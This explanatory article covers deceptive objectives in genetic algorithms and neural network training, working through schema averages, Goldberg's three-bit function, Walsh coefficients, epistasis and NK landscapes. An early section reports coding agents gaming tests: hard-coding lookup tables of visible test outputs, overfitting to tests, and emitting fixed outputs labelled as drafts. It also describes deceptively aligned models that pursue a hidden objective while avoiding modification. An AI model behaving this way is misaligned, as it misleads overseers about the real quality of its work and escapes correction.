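# Deceptive objectives: when optimizers settle on proxies instead of the intended goal

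## Three ways an optimizer ends up with a proxy

An objective is a rule that gives every candidate solution a score, and an optimizer is a procedure that searches for candidates with high scores. In evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that borrows its search methods from natural selection, an objective is deceptive when improving the score step by step leads the search away from the highest-scoring solution. Engineers also train neural networks by small improvements, and trained networks often settle on a proxy, a behavior that scores well in training but isn't the one the designer intended. Deception can cause this, but so can a badly chosen reward or uninformative training data, and each cause needs a different remedy.

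### Landscapes and how optimizers move on them

Researchers often picture an objective as a landscape, an image the biologist Sewall Wright introduced to the study of evolution in 1932. A landscape consists of the candidate solutions, a rule for which candidates are neighbors, and a height for each candidate equal to its score. For example, if the candidates are five-bit strings and two strings are neighbors when they differ in a single bit, each string has five neighbors. A local optimum is a candidate that scores higher than all its neighbors, even if a more distant candidate scores higher.

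The simplest optimizer is a hill climber. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) describes a version that scores every one-bit change to the current string, moves to the best of them, and stops when no change helps. Where it stops depends on where it starts. The basin of a solution is the set of starting points from which a given optimizer ends at that solution. A different optimizer, or the same one with longer steps, has different basins on the same landscape.

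A genetic algorithm works on a population of strings. It starts with random strings, scores them, copies the high scorers and drops the low scorers. It then alters the copies by flipping occasional bits (mutation) and exchanging stretches between two parents (crossover), and repeats the cycle. Crossover can join good pieces from different strings, so a single step may change many bits at once.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, adjusts the network's parameters, a long list of numbers that its behavior depends on. A loss function measures the network's error on the training examples. For each parameter, the algorithm calculates how the loss would change if that parameter alone moved slightly, then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It uses only the local slope of the loss and never compares networks whose parameters are very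 different.

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, gives the example of a household robot that receives positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Policy-gradient methods, a common type of reinforcement learning, let the model attempt a task several times, then adjust its parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The model learns only from what it tries, so a high reward for a behavior it never attempts has no effect on it.

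### One coding agent, three failures

A designer wants a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, to write a program that evaluates arithmetic expressions such as 3 × (4 + 2). Ten automatic tests check the result. The agent can solve the task, or it can hard-code by writing a program that looks up the correct answers to the ten tests.

**A misspecified reward.** Suppose the ten test expressions never change. A table of the ten answers then passes every test, just as a real evaluator would, and is far easier to write. An optimizer that returns the table has maximized the reward it was given, so the fault is in the reward.

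Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) observed almost exactly this in *SpecBench*. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one suite of tests, while a hidden suite combined the same features in realistic ways. When asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, where its "compiler" looked up each input. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent selected the table because it ranked attempts by visible score.

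Real cases usually combine more than one of these causes. The benchmark's own reference compiler passes every visible test, so a finished compiler would have beaten this table by three points. The objective was partly deceptive because a half-built compiler scores below a table. It was also misspecified, because a more complete table could pass every visible test too, and the reward could not then rank the compiler above it.

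A particular shortcut is not always rewarded, either. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) reviewed one of its own models' attempts at software repairs and found overfitting to visible tests in 30% of them. Those attempts succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the model overall. The model fetched an existing solution from elsewhere in 4.3% of attempts, and those succeeded 72.3% of the time. These are correlations, and hard tasks may produce both the overfitting and the failures, but they suggest that guessing which proxy a reward favors is unreliable.

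**A deceptive objective.** Now suppose four of the ten test expressions are generated at random on every run. A lookup table can store answers only for the six fixed expressions, so it scores six. A working evaluator scores ten, so the reward favors the intended behavior. But suppose the agent already has the table and changes its program a little at a time. If it replaces the table with a partial parser, the program handles the two simplest expressions, crashes on the others, and scores two. Adding operator precedence raises the score to three, and adding brackets raises it to ten. A search that accepts only improvements therefore keeps the table and stays at six.

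An agent that kept the table while building the parser would escape, because its score would never drop below six. Whether an objective is deceptive therefore depends on both the scores and which small changes the optimizer can make.

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, saw something close to this when they trained a small language model, Qwen 3 4B, to program in Lua. They gave a reward of 1 to a program that passed all its tests and, as an experiment, 0.2 to a program that ran without error but printed the wrong output. Despite the larger reward for correct programs, the models increasingly wrote programs that printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem, often with the claim that this was a "draft". Two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6% of a held-out set of problems, compared with 24.8% for a model trained without the partial credit.

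An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a genuine attempt passes 5% of the time, runs but gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, and otherwise crashes. It earns 0.05 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.17 on average, while printing "0" always earns 0.2. If the pass rate were 10%, the genuine attempt would earn more, at 0.22. Training pushes a model below the break-even pass rate toward printing "0", and the model then makes fewer of the attempts it could have learned from. This fits the two runs, in which the intended behavior had the highest reward but the models moved away from it, though two runs cannot establish that there was no path of increasing reward to that behavior.

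A more natural form of partial credit is the share of tests a program passes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, examined 392 problems that a model failed to solve in 16 attempts. They had a second language model sort the wrong programs into near misses, which a small fix would repair, and dead ends, which used an unsuitable method. Both kinds appeared on 318 problems, and on 116 of those the best dead end passed more tests than the best near miss. On one problem, a brute-force program that passed 84% of the tests before running out of time outscored a program with the right method and a single logical error.

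This is weaker than the toy example. The partial scores were misleading in some comparisons, but when Li and colleagues measured a whole training step, the effects of different attempts mostly cancelled out, and the probability of a known correct program hardly changed.

A separate kind of search failure occurs when the reward gives the optimizer no direction. If only a perfect program earns a reward and the model never writes one, every attempt scores zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that partial credit can help when success is rare. On a synthetic programming task, progress was faster and steadier after 100 training steps with credit for each test passed, followed by a switch to all-or-nothing reward. Li and colleagues tried a similar switch on ordinary programming problems and found no consistent gain. Partial credit helps when it ranks programs by how close they are to a full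 solution, and test counts do that on only some tasks.

**A tie in training.** Suppose finally that the reward is sound. Every test expression is new, a reviewer reads the code, and any hard-coded answer scores zero. Suppose also that the agent can't access the expected answers during training. One possible agent always solves the task. Another copies the answers if it can find them and solves the task otherwise. In training, both write the same programs and earn the same reward. They behave differently only after release, when a customer's folder contains the answers. Unlike a misspecified reward, which gives credit for hard-coding, this one would penalize it, but neither agent hard-codes an answer during training.

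*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to go to doors or to red things, since both do equally well in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this idea. A training situation gives no signal against a proxy if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the goal.

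Something other than the reward must then determine what the agent learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape, most of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. The training reward did not determine these choices, but they were far from random. Scores fitted to some of an agent's choices, one per object, predicted which object it favored in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape generally influenced choices more than color did, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. These were small agents in toy mazes, but the results show that a tie in reward need not produce erratic behavior.

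### What a stronger search changes

A stronger search helps against a deceptive objective. It can make more attempts, take longer jumps, or keep some low-scoring candidates. The working evaluator scores ten and the table six, so an optimizer that reaches the evaluator by any route will keep it. When Li and colleagues added a correct program to a group of failed attempts, the resulting training step clearly raised the probability of a correct solution, so the reward could distinguish the right answer once one was present.

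With a misspecified reward, more search can do harm because it also gives the optimizer more chances to find the exploit. Zhao and colleagues tracked the difference between visible and hidden test scores as their agents kept searching. The typical difference never closed, and the worst cases often grew worse. More capable models did show smaller differences, so making the model a better programmer has a different effect from letting it search longer against the same score. A misspecified reward needs to be replaced with a better one, and adding tests is an unreliable way to do that. In the *SpecBench* experiments, tests that combined features cut the difference on a database task from 35 percentage points to 9, but richer tests widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. The Qwen Team had more success when it filtered out faulty tasks and monitored how the agent reached its answer. The rate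 of tasks passed by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the rate passed cleanly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

When the intended behavior and the proxy both earn the maximum reward in training, a stronger optimizer is no more likely to find the intended one. Training can favor one over the other only if the network has a built-in bias or if new training situations reward the two differently.

A designer who can write the intended solution by hand can therefore diagnose the problem easily by scoring both it and the proxy. If the intended solution scores higher, the search failed. If it scores the same or lower, the designer can check whether the two would receive different rewards on inputs that training left out. The problem is in the training data if they would, and in the reward if they wouldn't.

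### Deceptive objectives and deceptive agents

The technical use of "deceptive" goes back to the 1980s. In a 1980 dissertation, Bethke constructed scoring functions that mislead a genetic algorithm because the short bit patterns (schemata) that match the best string have low average scores. Goldberg called such functions deceptive in work from 1987 onward, which Forrest and Mitchell review. The term describes a mismatch between a scoring rule and a search procedure. It doesn't imply any intent to deceive, and it applies even to strings of a few bits.

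A deceptive objective is different from a deceptive agent. Hubinger and colleagues use two terms for trained models that themselves pursue an objective. A proxy-aligned model has learned a stand-in that happens to serve the training objective. A deceptively aligned model understands the training objective but serves it only to avoid being modified, and its own objective is different. A deceptive objective can lead to a proxy even when no trained model pursues an objective of its own, and a model could become deceptively aligned on a landscape with no traps.

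One argument from Hubinger and colleagues concerns the optimization landscape. Gradient descent adjusts each part of a network given the current state of the other parts, so a component that is useful only in combination with others doesn't help until those others exist. Components with few dependencies should therefore form first. Hubinger and colleagues argue informally that pursuing a proxy takes fewer components than pursuing the real goal, which also requires a model of how the proxy relates to it. They expect such systems to become good at proxies early and possibly improve later, in which case the proxy would only delay learning the real goal.

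## How deception is defined in evolutionary computation

The lookup table in the coding example trapped a search that made only small changes. A genetic algorithm can make larger changes through crossover, so it may still reach the best string even if that string's neighbors score poorly. To learn what does mislead a genetic algorithm, researchers studied the average scores of large groups of strings, and the formal definitions of deception use those averages.

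### Schemata and building blocks

A schema is a pattern that fixes some bits of a string and leaves the others free, with an asterisk in each free position. For example, the schema 1\*0 matches the strings 100 and 110. A schema's order is the number of bits it fixes, so 1\*0 has order two. Its average score is the mean score of all strings that match it. Schemata compete if they fix the same positions to different values. For example, 0\*\* competes with 1\*\*, and 00\*, 01\*, 10\* and 11\* all compete with one another. Fixing k positions gives 2^k competitors, and every string matches exactly one of them.

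A genetic algorithm scores whole strings and never calculates the average of a schema. But each score is evidence about every schema the string matches. Whitley (1994), in *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, counts 2^L − 1 of these for a string of L bits, excluding the schema made up only of asterisks. For 20 bits that is more than a million. Most of the evidence concerns low-order schemata. In a random population of 100 strings, about 50 match any given order-one schema and about 12 match any given order-three schema, while a particular 20-bit string is almost certainly absent. The first generation therefore contains good evidence on whether 0 or 1 does better on average in the first position, long before the best string appears.

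John Holland, who developed the genetic algorithm in the 1970s, showed how this evidence affects the next generation. Kuo and Hwang (1996), in *A Genetic Algorithm with Disruptive Selection*, explain his Schema Theorem for an algorithm that copies strings in proportion to their scores. If M strings in the population match a schema, the expected number in the next generation is at least

M × (average score of those M strings ÷ average score of the population) × (1 − p_c × d/(L − 1)) × (1 − p_m)^o

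where p_c is the crossover rate, d the distance between the outermost fixed bits, p_m the chance that a bit mutates, and o the order. The ratio of averages is the effect of selection. The last two factors allow for the strings that stop matching because crossover cuts between the fixed bits or mutation flips one of them. Both factors are close to 1 when a schema has few fixed bits and they lie close together. Such a schema spreads exponentially for as long as its members keep the same advantage over the rest of the population.

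The building block hypothesis adds a claim about where this growth leads. As Forrest and Mitchell describe it, the algorithm first finds good low-order schemata, and crossover then combines them into good higher-order schemata until the population converges on the best region. The theorem implies that above-average patterns spread, but it doesn't guarantee that they are parts of the best string. Deception occurs when the patterns that spread are not parts of the best string.

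### Goldberg's three-bit function

Liepins and Vose (1991), in *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms*, credit the first function that misleads in every such comparison to Goldberg, in *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions*. It has only three bits. Yang, in *Adaptive Group Mutation for Tackling Deception in Genetic Search*, lists the scores:

| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
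|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The best string is 111, and the average over all eight is 15. The schema 0\*\* matches the first four strings, so its average is (28 + 26 + 22 + 0) ÷ 4 = 19. Its competitor 1\*\* averages (14 + 0 + 0 + 30) ÷ 4 = 11. The other two positions also favor 0:

| Fixed position | Average with 0 | Average with 1 |
|---|---|---|
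| First | 19 | 11 |
| Second | 17 | 13 |
| Third | 16 | 14 |

Fixing two bits might be expected to reveal the value of 1s, but 00 wins all three of these contests as well:

| Fixed positions | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 27 | 11 | 7 | 15 |
| First and third | 25 | 13 | 7 | 15 |
| Second and third | 21 | 13 | 11 | 15 |

Every string with exactly two 1s scores 0 and the best string scores 30, so each schema with two bits fixed to 1 averages 15. The average over all strings is also 15. Fixing the bits to 0 one at a time from the left raises it to 19, 27 and then 28. Fixing them to 1 instead gives 11, 15 and then 30, so the 1s have the higher average only when all three are in place.

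A calculation for one generation shows how these averages mislead the algorithm. Suppose a very large population contains the eight strings in equal numbers, and the algorithm copies them in proportion to their scores. The share of 111, the best string, doubles from 12.5% to 25%, making it the most common, so selection alone favors the right answer. But strings with a 1 in any given position score lower on average than strings with a 0 there, so the share of 1s falls from 50% to 37% in the first position, 43% in the second and 47% in the third. If crossover then broke up the strings and mixed their bits so thoroughly that each position became independent of the others, only 0.37 × 0.43 × 0.47, or about 7%, of the strings would be 111, and 19% would be 000.

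Real crossover mixes bits less thoroughly, and the amount of mixing depends on their positions. A common test joins ten copies of the function into a string of 30 bits. In *Solving Fully Deceptive Problems in Changing Environments*, Hill and O'Riordan scattered the three bits of each copy so that the outermost two were 20 positions apart. A single cut can fall in 29 places, and 20 of these separate the outermost two bits, compared with two when the three bits are adjacent. The schema averages are the same in both arrangements. In their experiments, a standard genetic algorithm with 200 strings converged quickly on the 000 blocks and failed to find the best string.

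On the same three bits, a hill climber that always moves to the best neighbor reaches 111 from 011, 101 and 110, because each is one flip away from 111, which scores 30. Counting 111 itself, half of the eight starting points therefore lie in the basin of the best string, although every contest between schemata favors 0.

### Degrees of deception

Liepins and Vose turned this pattern into definitions. A function is deceptive of order m if there is some non-optimal string whose schemata have the highest average in every contest of order m or lower. Goldberg's function is deceptive of order two, with 000 as that string.

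Their term "fully deceptive" is stricter. A function on n bits with a single best string is fully deceptive if every contest of order below n favors the schema containing that string's bitwise complement, the string with every bit flipped. At the other extreme, a function is fully easy if every contest favors the schema containing the best string. Any function in which each bit adds a fixed amount to the score is fully easy, because the better value of each bit doesn't depend on the other bits. Deception therefore requires interaction between bits, called epistasis.

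Bethke's earlier functions misled only up to a chosen order, which left open whether a function on longer strings could mislead at every order below the full string length. Liepins and Vose showed that one could, using a formula that works for any length above two. For ten bits, the string of all 1s scores 1 and the string of all 0s scores 0.95. A string with one 1 scores 0.8, and each additional 1 lowers the score by 0.1, until it reaches zero at nine 1s. The formula is an early example of what is now called a trap function.

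Most functions lie between the two extremes. Liepins and Vose proved that some functions lead away from the best string at low orders and toward it at higher ones, that others do the reverse, and that in others some sequences of schemata lead to the best string while others lead away from it. Their proof uses the fact that a function on n bits has 2^n scores and any given string matches 2^n schemata, if we include the one made only of asterisks. They showed that one can choose the averages of those schemata freely and that exactly one function will have them. A designer who sees good low-order averages therefore cannot be certain of anything about the higher orders.

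In 1991, Darrell Whitley introduced a second set of terms for deception in a group of N positions, which may be part of a longer string. The terms depend on the contests that fix fewer than N of those positions. The group "contains deception" if at least one of these contests leads away from the best pattern. It is "fully deceptive of order N", as Hill and O'Riordan restate the definition, if all of them lead away from the best pattern and toward the same other pattern, called the deceptive attractor. Researchers usually take the intermediate term, "consistently deceptive", to mean that none of these contests favors the best pattern, though the winners needn't all match one attractor. For example, when the best pattern is 111, one contest might favor 00 and another 01.

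"Order" means something different in each scheme. Liepins and Vose count the fixed bits in the largest schemata that still mislead, whereas Whitley counts the bits in the whole pattern. Goldberg's function is therefore deceptive of order two in the first scheme and fully deceptive of order three in the second. The schemes also classify the 30-bit test differently. Each of its ten blocks is fully deceptive in Whitley's sense, but the complete function isn't fully deceptive for Liepins and Vose, because competition among schemata that fix all three bits of a block favors 111. All these definitions use averages over every possible string, while selection acts on the strings in the population, a difference that critics later emphasized.

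### Why the attractor is the complement of the best string

Liepins and Vose's definition requires the attractor to be the complement of the best string, and Whitley proved that this must be the case. His proof needs only the order-one contests, each of which compares the best string's bit in one position with the opposite bit. If the function is fully deceptive, the opposite bit wins each of these contests and the attractor must contain it, so the attractor differs from the best string in every position.

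Goldberg needed three bits because the order-one contests cannot both be deceptive on two. If 11 is the best string, full deception would require f(00) + f(01) > f(10) + f(11) for the first position and f(00) + f(10) > f(01) + f(11) for the second. Adding the inequalities and cancelling gives f(00) > f(11), which contradicts the assumption that 11 is best.

Yang reports that Whitley showed the attractor is always either a local optimum or one bit away from one.

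Fully deceptive functions are not the hardest ones for an algorithm that knows they are deceptive, because full deception reveals where the best string is. *GA consistently deceptive functions are not challenging problems* (Venturini, 1995) describes a method that builds one string from the winners of the order-one contests and returns both that string and its complement. The string itself is the best one on a fully easy function, but on a consistently deceptive function every order-one contest goes the wrong way, so the complement is best. The method doesn't handle partial deception, where only some of the contests go the right way.

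Yang used the same fact without assuming that every position is misleading. His algorithm finds the positions where at least 85% of the population has the same bit, and flips the bits at all of those positions together in about 1% of new strings. On ten copies of Goldberg's function, a genetic algorithm without this step found the best string in 5 of 100 runs at a mutation rate of 0.001, and in 31 of 100 at about 0.003. With the step, it succeeded in 81 and 86 runs. The step made little difference at a mutation rate of about 0.03. Yang attributes this to patterns, deceptive or not, building up more slowly at that rate.

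### How the encoding matters

Deception also depends on how candidates are encoded as bits. Suppose a designer relabels the eight strings of Goldberg's function but keeps each candidate's score. The old 111 becomes 000, 000 becomes 100, 001 becomes 010, 010 becomes 001, 100 becomes 011, and 011 becomes 111, while 101 and 110 keep their labels. The best candidate is now 000, and the order-one averages favor 0 over 1 at every position, by 23 to 7, 20 to 10 and 21 to 9. The schemata with two 0s also have the highest order-two averages, at 26, 28 and 29. Changing only the encoding has turned a fully deceptive function into a fully easy one.

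Liepins and Vose found a single relabeling rule that makes every function in their fully deceptive family fully easy. It has limited practical use because choosing the right relabeling requires knowing where the deception lies. Yang considers finding that out as difficult as optimizing the function.

### Functions with several best strings

The definitions so far assume one attractor. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) extends them to functions with two best strings that are complements of each other, such as 000000 and 111111. The attractors are the strings halfway between, which for six bits means the twenty strings with three 1s. Most schemata contain several attractors, so Deb and colleagues call a contest deceptive if the schemata with the most attractors score at least as well as their competitors. For example, 10\*\*\*\* and 01\*\*\*\* each contain six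 attractors, while 00\*\*\*\* and 11\*\*\*\* each contain four attractors and one of the best strings. The contest is deceptive if the first two schemata average at least as high a score as the other two. Longer strings have exponentially more attractors but still only two best strings.

Kuo and Hwang tested a six-bit function of this type with a population of 64 and a mutation rate of 0.001. Without crossover, the two best strings filled an average of 33 of the 64 places after 100 generations. At a crossover rate of 0.35 the average fell to 6.4, and at rates of 0.65 and 0.95 neither string survived in any of the ten runs. Crossing the two best strings, 000000 and 111111, at the midpoint produces 000111 and 111000, which are both attractors.

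## Epistasis and how it is measured

Goldberg's function misleads a genetic algorithm because the effect of each bit depends on the other two, which is called epistasis. Changing the first bit from 0 to 1 raises the score by 30 points when the other two bits are both 1, but lowers it by 14, 22 or 26 points in the other three cases. Measuring epistasis shows which interaction makes the function deceptive.

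### Epistasis in genetics

William Bateson and his collaborators introduced the term "epistasis" in 1907 to explain why some crosses didn't produce offspring in the expected proportions. *Epistasis and the Evolution of Antimicrobial Resistance* (2017) gives an example from fruit flies. A mutation called *bw* gives an otherwise normal fly brown eyes, and a mutation called *cn* gives it bright red ones. A fly with both mutations has white eyes, so the effect of *bw* depends on whether the fly also carries *cn*.

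The same idea applies to bit strings. If two changes each raise a score from 0 to 1 and don't interact, both together raise it to 2. A result of 3 or 1.5 would be epistasis, although each change would still help in every context. Sign epistasis is a more severe form, in which a change that helps in one context hurts in another. *Mechanistic causes of sign epistasis and its applications* (2024) describes it as common, both within single genes and between genes. All three bits of Goldberg's function show sign epistasis.

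Two changes can also each hurt alone but help together, which geneticists call reciprocal sign epistasis. *Environmental Dependence of Genetic Constraint* (2013) gives the example of two mutations in the mold *Aspergillus niger*, one causing arginine deficiency and the other pyrimidine deficiency. A landscape can have more than one peak only if it has reciprocal sign epistasis somewhere. On Goldberg's function, changing either of the first two bits of 001 alone lowers the score from 26 to 0, while changing both gives 111, which scores 30.

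### Which interactions can mislead

Deception requires sign epistasis, and milder interactions are not enough. Without it, each bit has one value that scores better whatever the other bits are. When two competing schemata differ in one fixed bit, each string in one has a counterpart in the other that differs only in that bit. The string with the better value scores higher in every such pair, so its schema has the higher average. Repeating the comparison for each fixed bit shows that the schema with all the better values has the highest average among its competitors. The best string has the better value at every bit, so it belongs to all of these top schemata, and the function is fully easy.

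Forrest and Mitchell illustrate this with a small function that squares the binary number a two-bit string represents, so 00, 01, 10 and 11 score 0, 1, 4 and 9. Changing the second bit from 0 to 1 adds 1 point if the first bit is 0 and 5 points if it is 1. The bits therefore interact, but changing a 0 to a 1 always raises the score. Strings with a 1 in the first position average 6.5, compared with 0.5 for those with a 0. For the second position, the averages are 5 and 2.

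If a and b are the two bits, the score is 4a + b + 4ab. Liepins and Vose proved that a polynomial is fully easy if all its coefficients have the same sign, as they do here, or if each bit's own effect is larger than the combined effect of its interactions. In both classes, no bit changes from helpful to harmful.

Even reciprocal sign epistasis doesn't guarantee deception. A bacterium might carry a gene for a toxin and a gene for a pump that exports it. The toxin alone harms the cell and the pump alone wastes energy, but together they let it kill competitors. With made-up scores of 0 for neither gene, −1 for one alone and 2 for both, a hill climber that starts with neither gene is stuck. But cells with the toxin gene average 0.5 and cells without it average −0.5, and the pump gene has the same averages. Every comparison between schemata favors the best combination, so this function is fully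 easy despite its two peaks.

### The Walsh expansion

The Walsh expansion separates a function into the effects of single bits, pairs, triples and larger groups. It represents each bit by a sign, +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1. Each group has one term, the product of its bits' signs multiplied by a weight called the Walsh coefficient. The sign products are discrete versions of functions that Joseph Walsh published in 1923. Bethke applied them to genetic algorithms, and Goldberg later wrote an introduction to bring the method into wider use.

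If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the signs of the three bits, Goldberg's function is

f = 15 + 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + 6s₁s₂ + 5s₁s₃ + 3s₂s₃ − 8s₁s₂s₃

The constant, 15, is the average score. Each other coefficient is also an average over all eight strings, but with each score first multiplied by the product of the signs of the bits in that coefficient's group. For the first bit, this gives (28 + 26 + 22 + 0 − 14 − 0 − 0 − 30) ÷ 8 = 4. For all three bits together, the product is +1 for strings with an even number of 1s and −1 for the others, so the coefficient is (28 + 0 + 0 + 0 − 26 − 22 − 14 − 30) ÷ 8 = −8.

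Adding the terms recovers the original scores:

| Term | Contribution to 000 | Contribution to 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | +15 | +15 |
| First bit | +4 | −4 |
| Second bit | +2 | −2 |
| Third bit | +1 | −1 |
| First and second | +6 | +6 |
| First and third | +5 | +5 |
| Second and third | +3 | +3 |
| All three | −8 | +8 |
| **Score** | **28** | **30** |

A function on n bits has 2^n scores and 2^n coefficients, and either list determines the other. *The Influence of Higher-Order Epistasis on Biological Fitness Landscape Topography* (2018) describes the same one-to-one correspondence between a genetic landscape and the full set of interactions among its mutations.

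The expansion also gives the schema averages. Liepins and Vose proved that replacing the sign of each free bit with 0 is enough, because half the matching strings have +1 there and half have −1. The average of 11\* is therefore 15 − 4 − 2 + 6 = 15, and the average of 00\* is 15 + 4 + 2 + 6 = 27. The term for all three bits disappears from the average of any schema with a free bit, so contests of order one or two provide no evidence of it.

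That term alone makes 111 the best string. Without it, 111 would score 22 and 000 would score 36. *An Investigation of Messy Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg, Deb and Korb, 1990) uses this kind of truncation to define what an algorithm should find if it considers interactions among at most k bits. The "truncated order-k solution" is the best string after setting all coefficients for groups of more than k bits to zero. For Goldberg's function, it is 000 when k is one or two and 111 when k is three.

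The sign of the triple coefficient matters as much as its size. If it were +8 instead of −8, all averages of order one and two would stay the same, but 000 would score 44 and no other string would score more than 16. The function would be fully easy, although every interaction would be as strong as before.

### Bethke's construction

Bethke instead chose the coefficients first, to obtain a deceptive function. Liepins and Vose describe his construction for strings of n bits, which uses an even number d that is at least 2 and less than n − 1. Every single-bit coefficient is 1, every group of d + 1 bits has the same negative coefficient, and all other coefficients, including the average, are zero.

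The single-bit terms favor 0 in every position. The larger groups cannot affect a schema that fixes d bits or fewer, so the schema whose fixed bits are all 0 scores highest in every comparison up to order d. In the string of all 1s, however, every group of d + 1 signs has a product of −1, because d + 1 is odd. Multiplying by the negative coefficient makes each of these terms positive. If the coefficient is large enough, these terms outweigh the single-bit terms and the string of all 1s has the highest score.

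With four bits, d = 2 and a coefficient of −4 for each triple, the scores depend only on the number of 1s:

| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −12 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 12 |

Schemata with one fixed bit average 1 if the bit is 0 and −1 if it is 1. With two fixed bits, the averages are 2 for 00, 0 for 01 and 10, and −2 for 11. The function is deceptive of order two, yet 0000, the string that matches all the schemata with the highest averages, has the lowest score. The strings with a single 1 are local optima and score only two points less than the best string, so a search that accumulates 0s may well stop at one of them.

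Deb and colleagues also used low-order Walsh coefficients to construct one of their deceptive functions with two best strings.

### Epistasis variance

The squares of the Walsh coefficients show how much of the variation in scores comes from each size of group of bits. Without the coefficient for the average, the squares add up to the variance of the scores over all strings, which is 155 for Goldberg's function. The single-bit terms contribute 16 + 4 + 1 = 21, or about 14%. The pairs contribute 70, or 45%, and the triple contributes 64, or 41%.

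In *Epistasis Variance*, Davidor proposed using epistasis to judge how well an encoding suits a genetic algorithm. The measure compares each string's actual score with a prediction that treats the bits as independent. The prediction is the overall average plus the average effect of each bit value in the string. For 111 in Goldberg's function, it is 15 − 4 − 2 − 1 = 8, which is 22 points too low. Epistasis variance is the mean squared error of these predictions over all strings. For Goldberg's function it is 134, the variance left after subtracting the 21 due to single bits. *Epistasis for real encoding in genetic algorithms* (Rochet, Slimane and Venturini, 1996) used the Walsh expansion to show that Davidor's measure captures how well a linear function approximates the scores.

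Epistasis variance depends on the encoding. The relabeling that made Goldberg's function fully easy leaves the total variance at 155 but changes the single-bit coefficients to 8, 5 and 6. These now account for 125 of the 155, so epistasis variance falls from 134 to 30. Heckendorn (1999) likewise found in *Walsh Analysis, Epistasis, and Optimization Problem Difficulty for Evolutionary Algorithms* that a suitable representation reduces epistasis and often makes a problem easier to solve. Davidor warned that too little epistasis also makes a genetic algorithm relatively inefficient. If the bits don't interact at all, a much simpler method can choose the better value for each bit separately.

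Squaring the coefficients discards their signs, which limits what the measure can predict. Goldberg's function and the version with +8 as its triple coefficient both have an epistasis variance of 134, although the first is fully deceptive and the second is fully easy. *2epistasis of fitness functions* proposes an additional measure that accounts for pairs of bits as well as single bits, and equals zero when there are no interactions among three or more bits. It would distinguish Goldberg's function from one with only pairwise interactions, but it wouldn't show whether the triple term favors the best string.

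### The NK model

The NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the late 1980s, makes the interactions between parts random, whereas Goldberg and Bethke designed theirs to mislead. It also lets the researcher control how many interactions there are. N is the number of parts, each represented by a bit, and K is the number of other parts that affect each part's contribution to the score. A table of random numbers gives each part's contribution for every combination of its own bit and the K others. The total score is the sum of these contributions.

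When K = 0, each part has its own better value and the landscape has a single peak. As K rises, flipping one bit replaces more of the contributions with new random numbers, K + 1 on average, so neighboring strings have less similar scores and the number of local optima grows. At the maximum, K = N − 1, a flip replaces every contribution, and a string's score contains no information about its neighbors' scores. A string is then a local optimum if its own score is higher than those of its N neighbors. Since all N + 1 scores are independent and random, the chance of this is 1/(N + 1), and the expected number of local optima is 2^N/(N + 1). For 20 bits, this is about 50,000, compared with one when K = 0.

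A landscape can have many local optima without being deceptive, and separate deceptive blocks can also produce many. In the 30-bit test with ten deceptive blocks, Goldberg and colleagues count 1,024 local optima, only one of which is the best string. Anyone who knew which bits belonged together could solve each block separately by trying its eight patterns. In an NK landscape the groups of interacting bits usually overlap, so changing a bit can raise one group's contribution and lower another's.

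Forrest and Mitchell point out that calculating a function's Walsh coefficients generally requires scoring every string, which would already reveal the best one. NK landscapes with small K are an exception. Heckendorn showed that when a score is a sum of parts that each depend on a few bits, no interaction involves more bits than the largest part. With N = 100 and K = 2, each contribution depends on three bits, so at most 701 of the 2^100 coefficients can be nonzero. A computer can calculate them quickly from the tables.

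Knowing every coefficient still doesn't make the best string easy to find. Heckendorn concluded that such problems can be NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of bits. *Genetic algorithm behavior in the MAXSAT domain* examines a related problem, MAXSAT, which asks for the true-or-false values that satisfy as many logical conditions as possible. Each condition usually involves only a few variables, so calculating the exact averages of low-order schemata is quick even for very large problems. If those averages reliably led to the best solution, they would give a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem. The paper therefore argues that nontrivial MAXSAT problems must be deceptive unless such an algorithm exists. This is a looser sense of deception than Liepins and Vose's, because the averages could also fail by being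 uninformative, and the argument doesn't identify which particular problems mislead a search.

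## Trap functions and the time needed to escape them

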